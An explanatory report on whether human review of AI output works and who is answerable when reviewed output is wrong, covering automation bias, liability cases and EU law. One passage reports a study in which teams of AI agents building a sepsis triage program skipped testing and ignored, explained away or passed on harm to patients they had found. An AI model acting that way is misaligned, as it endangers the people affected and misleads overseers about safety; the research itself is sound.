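The experiment supported this kind of split. People were less accurate than the AI on statements where it was confident, mostly because they trusted their own judgement too much. The best policy let the AI decide those statements and gave people the uncertain ones. Showing people the AI's probability for the uncertain statements made almost no further difference. The researchers then tested five policies on people, and each policy's accuracy was within 1.6 percentage points of the predicted figure.

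When a person had to make every decision, AI help was clearly useful. A three-level confidence signal worked about as well as exact probabilities, so a company that can't automate decisions may not need an elaborate display.

A stronger model reduces what people can contribute. In an August 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how the best fact-checking policy would change if GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-4o. The policy would still send people a substantial share of statements, though far fewer than before, and would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. They calculated this from people's earlier behaviour and didn't rerun the experiment with the new model.

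Companies shouldn't assume these results apply directly to contracts. The radiology AI was an image classifier from 2019, and its researchers caution that their conclusion may not hold for generative AI. Both tasks had a yes-or-no answer, whereas a summary can leave something out. Splitting the work this way also requires dependable probabilities, so a company should set its threshold by the system's measured accuracy at each confidence level.

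People and AI systems may still be able to work together better. In an interview with MIT IDE, a research initiative on the digital economy, Alex Moehring suggested training people to combine several pieces of evidence, or training AI systems to concentrate on what people overlook. In contract review, such a system might search old amendments while a manager reads the main text. It could be more useful to the manager than a general system, even if it were less accurate on its own.

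### What a clear boundary specifies

A usable rule for human review specifies who checks which claims, against what evidence and with how much time. It also gives someone the authority to stop the process and lists what the system may do without approval. A rule that only requires a human to review the output leaves out nearly everything that determines whether the review will work.

For the contract summary, the company could divide the work like this:

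| Part of the summary | Who checks it | Evidence | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice period, renewal date, renewal price | The employee who requested the summary | The clause and all later amendments | Two minutes each |
| Planned cancellation date | The manager | The termination clause and a calendar | Two minutes |
| Names of the parties | A program | The company's list of suppliers | None |
| Everything else | An auditor | The full contract | One hour for each of five contracts a month |

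The employee looks for a renewal price in the contract even if the summary doesn't mention one, so that the check also covers omissions.

The rule also has to fit into the working day. Checking three terms in each of forty summaries would take four hours. But if the company cancels or renews only three contracts a day, the employee can check each contract's summary when someone plans to do so, which takes 18 minutes a day. Checking at that point also covers amendments signed after the AI wrote the summary.

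The employee can hold back a cancellation plan without the manager's agreement. If two clauses conflict, the plan is put on hold until a lawyer reviews it. The system may write summaries, link each figure to its clause and report conflicts without approval, but it may not send a notice to the supplier or enter an unchecked deadline in the company's calendar.

Comparing one figure with one clause is much easier than judging whether a page of text looks right. Suppose this method raises the share of errors that reviewers correct to 95% and lowers the share of correct figures they wrongly change to 0.1%. An error rate of 2% would then fall to about 0.2%, compared with 1.98% for a reviewer who only looks over the summary. These percentages are invented, and the company would have to test whether its own employees come close to them.

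### NIST's suggested actions

NIST attaches dozens of voluntary actions to human-AI configuration, and several cover parts of such a rule. It suggests that organisations:

- record human oversight roles and responsibilities in their inventory of AI systems;
- define acceptable uses for each arrangement, including the kinds of request that a system should refuse;
- test people's proficiency separately from the AI's capabilities;
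- track the results of human-AI arrangements over time and use them to make improvements;
- involve the people who will use a system in testing it, including in crises and ethically sensitive situations;
- test whether users can follow the instructions;
- have people review content where the AI is known to perform poorly;
- make sure that the people who monitor reported problems can evaluate the system and pass problems on quickly.

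Testing people and systems separately is probably the most useful of these. A company that knows only that its AI is 98% accurate and its staff are well trained can't tell whether review helps. It needs the system's error rate and both of the reviewer's rates.

The advice to use human review where a model performs poorly also agrees with the evidence for splitting cases between reviewers and automated systems. NIST doesn't recommend reviewing everything and notes that different uses may need different levels of oversight.

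None of these actions, however, specifies what share of errors a reviewer should catch or the minimum time a check should take. An organisation could name a reviewer in its inventory, write a policy and collect feedback, and still give that reviewer forty summaries a day to check. These details largely determine whether the review works, but NIST leaves them to each organisation because the right amount of review varies so much.

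### When several reviewers share the job

Adding a second reviewer can make the first less careful. If two reviewers each catch half of the errors independently, together they catch 75%. If each relaxes because the other is there and catches only 30%, together they catch 51%, barely more than one careful reviewer catches alone. The second reviewer may also change correct answers to wrong ones.

People tend to feel less responsible for acting when they believe others could act too, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. John Darley and Bibb Latané demonstrated it in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), where students heard someone apparently having a seizure over an intercom. Among students who believed nobody else could hear, 85% reported it before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who believed four others could hear it too.

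Teams of AI agents can show a similar pattern. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave software tasks either to one agent or to a team of a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Anthropic model. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Meeting both goals was impossible, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings.

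With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's program caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. On a news recommendation task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, so a small gap on one task does not guarantee a small gap on another.

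Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data. When they found that it missed sick patients, they were more likely to ignore the problem, explain it away or leave it to another agent. In a statistical analysis across the models, the gap on the sepsis task shrank from 24 points to 4 once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it. This is good evidence, though not proof, that diffusion of responsibility was a main cause on that task. On the news task, the link was clear for only one model.

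The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, one agent who was responsible for the whole program and could change any part of it. Averaged across models, this raised the share of sepsis cases caught by about 32 percentage points over the ordinary team. The lead alone added 26 points and the specification alone added 15, but the lead's effect was uneven across models. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems, and neither did telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety.

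Srinivasan and colleagues took the idea of a safety lead from research on people, but their results can't show how well one would work among people in an office. AI agents don't get tired, fear for their jobs or worry about offending a colleague. They may also stay within their assigned tasks because developers train them to follow instructions closely. All the models came from one company, and the researchers designed the tasks to force a choice between safety and savings.

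The experiment applies more directly to a manager who supervises a team of agents. One agent might extract the clauses, another write the summary and a third check its wording, without any of them comparing the notice period with the signed contract. A manager who sees that three agents handled the summary could easily assume that one of them had checked the notice period against the contract.

The experiment suggests a design worth testing in teams of people, in which one named person is responsible for the whole result and can change any part of it or stop the work. In the contract case, the company could make the employee who requests the summary responsible for the three critical terms, even if a colleague and a second AI system also look at them. The employee needs access to the contract and the power to delay the cancellation, or they could be blamed for an error they had no way to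 prevent.

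## Who is answerable when a reviewed AI output is wrong?

When AI output turns out to be wrong, courts have mostly held the organisation that used the system or the professional who signed the output responsible, and have not let either blame the software. This seems fair when the person or organisation could have found the error. It is harder to justify for a reviewer who had only a few seconds per case, whose responsibility remains unsettled in both law and ethics.

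Someone answerable for an error may deserve blame, owe an explanation or have to pay, and these can fall on different parties. In the contract example, the company has to pay another year's fees because it signed the contract, regardless of who misread the notice period. Whether the manager who approved the summary deserves any blame is a separate question.

### Knowledge and control

Philosophers usually set two conditions for blaming a person. The person must have known the relevant facts, or been able to find them out, and must have had enough control to act differently. Ignorance is no excuse if it is the person's own fault. A manager who had time to read a contract but never opened it can't excuse a mistake by saying that the summary looked fine.

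Now suppose the manager has one hour a day to approve forty summaries, or 90 seconds each. Checking the notice period alone takes two minutes. The manager knows that some summaries contain errors but can't find out whether this one does. The manager can reject summaries but has no evidence for deciding which ones, and rejecting them all would amount to refusing the job.

For this error, the manager meets neither condition. The manager may still be at fault for an earlier choice, such as agreeing to sign forty documents a day without telling anyone that the checks were impossible. Similarly, we blame drunk drivers for deciding to drink before they drove.

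Other people in the case knew more and could change more:

| | What they could know | What they could change |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | That some summaries are wrong | Reject a summary, or report the lack of time |
| Company | How often its summaries are wrong, and how long reviewers spend on each | Workload, staffing and which terms need a check |
| AI supplier | How the system tends to fail | The system's accuracy, and whether figures link to clauses |

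Some real reviewers have had much less than 90 seconds. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program had picked out the requests and the doctors signed the rejections. Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. If the figure is right, the doctors can't have made a medical judgement about each patient before signing.

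### Is there a responsibility gap?

Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody can justly be blamed. Normally, an operator who uses a machine as its manual describes accepts responsibility for the results, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine does something other than what the manual says it will do. For example, someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

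A machine that changes with experience doesn't fit this scheme. Matthias imagines lifts that adapt to the traffic in an office tower. They leave an executive stuck on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses an expensive meeting. The operator didn't choose this behaviour, and the manufacturer couldn't have predicted it. Matthias concludes that neither had enough control to deserve blame, and he calls the result a responsibility gap.

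Matthias rejects human review as a way to close the gap for a machine that diagnoses lung cancer where no pathologist is available, because nobody would need the machine if an expert could verify its diagnoses. He also considers supervision impossible when a machine has information that its operator lacks, or works too fast to follow. His argument fits the manager with only 90 seconds fairly well, but it is too strong for many office tasks, since comparing one figure with a linked clause takes far less time than writing a summary.

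The argument is weakest where it concludes that nobody is responsible for an error because nobody could predict it. People are often responsible for a risk they chose to take, even if they couldn't tell which harm would follow. Matthias denies that statistics can fill the responsibility gap, because knowing that 97% of lifts run well is no guarantee against a bad one. But a company that knows its system's error rate can decide to have someone check the clauses where an error would be expensive, even though it doesn't know where the errors are.

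Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. Sven Nyholm, in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018), argued that people who use automated systems supervise or manage them, so responsibility stays with whoever sets the system's goals and can update or stop it. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), argued that holding someone responsible is a flexible practice that can adapt to new technology.

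These replies seem right about who should pay and who should prevent the next error. They are less convincing about blame, because a company can take every sensible precaution and still cause harm. This can also happen without AI. Matthias describes a remotely controlled Mars vehicle that falls into a hole during a sandstorm, through no fault of the technician, and society bears the cost. For most reviewed AI output, though, somebody chose the workload and the system, so there are usually decisions to examine before concluding that nobody is at fault.

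### The moral crumple zone

A second worry is that people will be too quick to assign blame and will blame the wrong person. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human in an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. When the system fails, the nearest human operator takes the blame despite having had only limited control over what happened, and this protects the technology's reputation.

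One of Elish's cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators shut off the pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the water level in a critical tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank. That tank stayed full, and they misjudged the level. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with the pipe where the accident began.

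Her other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. The plane then tilted so steeply that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped announcing the stall. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but had not yet done so on this plane.

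News reports in the United States focused on the pilots. US aviation rules also make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, however much of the flight the computer controls. Elish writes that responsibility hasn't spread across the system the way control has.

On 21 May 2026 the Paris appeal court convicted Air France and Airbus of corporate manslaughter over the 2009 Atlantic crash, reversing their 2023 acquittal, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026). Prosecutors had pointed to poor training and a failure to follow up on earlier sensor problems. The court found the companies "solely and entirely responsible", according to Daily Sabah's *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026). The president of the victims' association said the verdict had "rehabilitated" the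 dead pilots.

The ruling shows that a court can look beyond the people closest to an accident when assigning responsibility, but that doing so can be slow and difficult. The court fined each company €225,000 almost 17 years after the crash, and both said they would appeal. The official investigators, who attributed the stall to the crew's actions, haven't withdrawn their findings.

Elish doesn't think every accident produces a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and blame went to the manufacturer. The technicians had no way to see the malfunction, and months of inquiry had already identified the cause by the time the press reported it. A manager who signs off on a wrong contract summary is in a worse position than the technicians were, because the error is visible afterwards next to the manager's signature,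 and people easily forget how little time the manager had.

An operator can be in a moral crumple zone and still have done something wrong. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had failed to classify her correctly, and Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. The US National Transportation Safety Board named the safety driver's distraction by a phone as the probable cause and faulted Uber for poor supervision of its drivers. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The driver neglected the job, but Uber had designed a job that consisted of watching for hours while almost nothing happened, which Bainbridge had described 35 years earlier as a poor use of people.

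### The case for a named professional

Many people would reply to Elish that a named professional must still sign off on AI output. If that person faces no consequences for approving a bad output, they have little reason to check it, and an organisation can spread the blame so widely that no one is answerable.

A small incentive can be enough to make a manager check. In the earlier example, leaving a notice period unchecked cost the company $300 on average, and the check cost $2 of the manager's time. A manager who bears none of the loss gains nothing from checking. If a bonus or reputation makes the manager bear even 1% of it, the manager's expected loss is $3, which is more than the cost of the check.

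Some experiments support this. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, who ran the flight simulations on automation bias, found that participants who had to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both omission and commission. Shaw and Nave's participants also overrode more wrong advice when they had money at stake and got feedback.

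In both experiments, however, people had the means to find an error. The manager has 90 seconds for a check that takes two minutes, and raising their share of the loss to 100% would not give them more time. It could also make them reject good summaries if the company punishes missed errors but ignores delays.

The argument for holding a named professional answerable is good, provided the job makes checking possible. It also applies to whoever sets the workload. A director who is answerable for the number of summaries per reviewer has a reason to keep that number realistic, which the reviewer's signature does not provide.

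### Should institutions have to prove that oversight works?

Ben Green, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, objects to the oversight rules themselves. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 policies and argued that the evidence suggests people can't do the oversight the policies require. As a result, he argued, the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let vendors and agencies avoid accountability for the harm.

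The second flaw is more serious. If everyone knew that a check was useless, it would only waste money. But a government agency that hesitates to let a program cut people's benefits might go ahead because a caseworker will approve each decision, even if that approval doesn't make the program any safer.

Green proposes that an agency should first justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned oversight works. The agency could then adopt the algorithm only if the public reviewed and approved this justification through a democratic process. This moves the burden of proof from the front-line worker, who would otherwise have to explain each missed error, to the agency that designed the job. The agency could test its oversight by planting errors in a trial run and counting how many its staff correct.

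The public review Green proposes takes time, and a program that makes mistakes may still make fewer than overworked caseworkers working without it. If agencies have to justify the algorithm but never the existing procedure, a worse existing procedure could stay in place for years. An agency could meet this objection by measuring both. Green was writing about governments, which owe the public explanations that a company renting software does not.

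Time pressure is one of the problems Green has continued to stress. He said that people who review decisions to ban email accounts "are on a tight schedule" and have many cases to get through, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

### Meaningful human control

The idea of "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where campaigners wanted people rather than computers to remain in control of decisions to kill, and so remain morally responsible for them. The phrase is popular partly because it is vague. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to make it precise with two conditions:

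- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings.
- **Tracing.** It is always possible to trace an outcome back to at least one person involved in designing or operating the system. That person must be able to understand what the system can do and accept that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

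A system could meet both conditions without anyone approving each output, and having a reviewer doesn't guarantee that it meets either. The contract summary fails the tracking condition if the system handles a notice period the same way as a postcode, although everyone who uses it cares far more about the notice period. It fails the tracing condition if the only person the company can name is a manager who doesn't know how the system tends to go wrong.

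The tracing condition improves on a rule that only requires a human "in the loop", because it directs attention to the people who choose and design the system. But it doesn't settle how much understanding is enough, and a company could technically meet it by naming a well-trained person with no power to change anything. The condition is therefore of little practical use without something like Green's demand for evidence.

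### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between the provider, which develops an AI system, and the deployer, which uses it. These duties apply only to high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, so they probably wouldn't cover the company's contract summaries.

Providers have to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

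- understand the system's abilities and limits;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse it;
- stop the system.

When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

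The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A reviewer with seconds per case arguably lacks the necessary support, but the AI Act sets no minimum time. IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, says teams often point to an organisational chart and assume that this is enough.

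The AI Act's division of duties between provider and deployer fits the causes of automation bias badly. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that only the provider has an explicit duty to make reviewers aware of this bias. Yet the deployer controls the reviewers' workload, training and working conditions. They think the deployer should have a matching duty, and that Article 26 can plausibly be read to include one. They also see a considerable risk that providers will treat their own duty as a simple notification requirement. General warnings have done little to change people's decisions, so such a notice would probably achieve little.

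Enforcement is difficult too. Suppose a reviewer approves an AI system's rejection of a qualified job applicant. The reviewer may have deferred to the system or reached the same view independently, and a single decision rarely shows which. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could look for signs such as the time stamps on decisions. Three hundred approvals at four seconds each would be much better evidence of deference than the one rejection. Many decisions also have no agreed right answer against which to measure the reviewer's error.

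These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for employment and credit, the National Law Review reports. For systems built into products such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. Breaking them can lead to large fines, but the fines don't compensate the rejected applicant. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make compensation claims easier but withdrew it in 2025.

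### When a human signature doesn't count

EU data protection law already limits decisions that no human really makes. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. This right has exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that the law authorises.

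In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for companies to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee approve each decision. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculated the probability that a person would repay a loan and sold this score to lenders, who made the final decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender relied heavily on it.

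Laux and Ruschemeier say this can be true even when the person at the lender has real power to decide differently. They therefore argue that a company could follow every oversight rule in the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR. The court looked at how the whole process worked, which is close to what Green and Elish ask for, and it moved responsibility to the firm that produced the score.

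The ruling leaves open how to measure heavy reliance. If a loan officer follows the score in 98 cases out of 100, the officer may be deferring to it, or the score may be good. The agreement rate alone doesn't show which, but a lender could find out by including some wrong scores in a test and recording whether the officer notices them.

### Liability for defective software

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once the person has shown that it is likely.

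If a defect and a third party's mistake together cause harm, the manufacturer remains fully liable to the injured person. Suppose a diagnostic system misses a tumour because of a defect, and a hurried radiologist approves the result. The manufacturer can't reduce the patient's compensation by pointing to the radiologist's mistake, though national law may let it recover some of the money from the hospital afterwards. A contract can't exclude the manufacturer's liability, but the patient's own carelessness can reduce the compensation.

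The directive won't help the company with the wrong notice period, because it compensates individuals for injury, property damage and lost data, and doesn't cover purely financial losses. It also states that information is not a product. Courts will have to decide what this means for a chatbot that gives somebody a false and dangerous answer, since the software's defect is the information it produces.

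### Where courts have placed the blame

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline was liable for its chatbot's error. Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother's death in 2022, and it wrongly told him that he could claim the discount after travelling. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot told him, and that he could have found the correct policy through a link in the answer.

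A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected both arguments in February 2024. It held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether the text comes from a static page or a chatbot, and that a customer has no reason to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay about C$800. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning fits the conditions of knowledge and control because only the airline could test and correct the chatbot.

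Lawyers who cite invented cases usually have to answer for them personally. In *Mata v. Avianca*, one lawyer did the research with ChatGPT, and another signed the filing without reading the cases. The court fined both of them and their firm a total of $5,000. It found nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but it held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. Invented citations are the clearest case for blaming the reviewer, because looking up a citation takes a few minutes and any lawyer knows how to do it.

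Responsibility is less clear when several people handle a document. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a 2025 California case, a lawyer used AI to produce an outline and sent it to colleagues at a second firm, who put its citations into a brief. Nobody at either firm checked them. The special master, a court-appointed private lawyer, ordered the firms to pay about $31,000 but chose not to penalise the individual lawyers. The High Court in London went further that year in a judgment on two cases with invented citations. It warned individual lawyers and also asked the people who run law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical measures.

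In August 2025, a Florida jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal crash in 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla with its Autopilot driver-assistance system switched on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph, killed Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The jury set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was roughly $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

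Tesla argued that McGee was solely to blame and that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers" (Insurance Journal, 2026). McGee had also kept his foot on the accelerator, which overrode part of the system. The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed.

Several groups have supported the appeal. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) stresses that the jury found the driver primarily responsible. Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the net compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Based on Tesla's share of the compensation, that limit would be about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which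 filed a brief in July, listed the case as pending.

The jury's split is a useful alternative to choosing one culprit, whatever happens on appeal. McGee could see the road and chose to look away, so he isn't a good example of an operator without control. Tesla could still bear part of the blame for designing and selling the system in a way that encouraged drivers to look away. For an AI summary, a similar split could give the reviewer a small share of the blame for signing without reading, and the employer a larger share for setting a workload that made reading impossible.

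### Providers' terms and what their products encourage

AI companies' terms of use place most of the responsibility for checking on the user. In its December 2024 terms, OpenAI told users not to treat output as their only source of facts or as a substitute for professional advice. It also told them to evaluate output for accuracy before using or sharing it, with human review where appropriate. The terms limited OpenAI's liability to $100 or what the user had paid in the previous 12 months, whichever was more. Business users had to cover OpenAI's costs if their use of the service led a third party to sue OpenAI. Anthropic similarly told users in its 2025 consumer terms to confirm output independently before relying on it.

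The products discourage checking. Their answers are worded confidently, often without a link that would make checking quick, and people buy them to save the time that checking takes. These terms assign responsibility to the user because nobody can describe what the machine will do, whereas the user in Matthias's account accepts responsibility because a manual describes it.

Tesla's marketing is an extreme example of the same conflict. Its formal instructions told drivers to stay attentive, but a 2016 promotional video stated that "the person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons", according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. It later emerged that Tesla had staged the footage. By describing the driver this way, Tesla came close to presenting them as a moral crumple zone.

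The conflict can persist even when a product becomes safer. Anthropic replaced most Claude Code permission requests with an automated check, which is probably an improvement because the human approvals caught so little. But the change moves control from the user to the provider, and responsibility should move with it. If the terms still make the user bear the loss when the check fails, the user is answerable for a decision the product was designed to make for them.

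Terms of use bind only the customer who accepts them, so a third party who is harmed can still sue the provider. Consumer law may also override unfair clauses. A business customer has less protection and often has to negotiate its own. If the employee wrote the contract summary on a $20-a-month account under OpenAI's 2024 terms, the company could expect to recover at most $240 of the $30,000 it lost.
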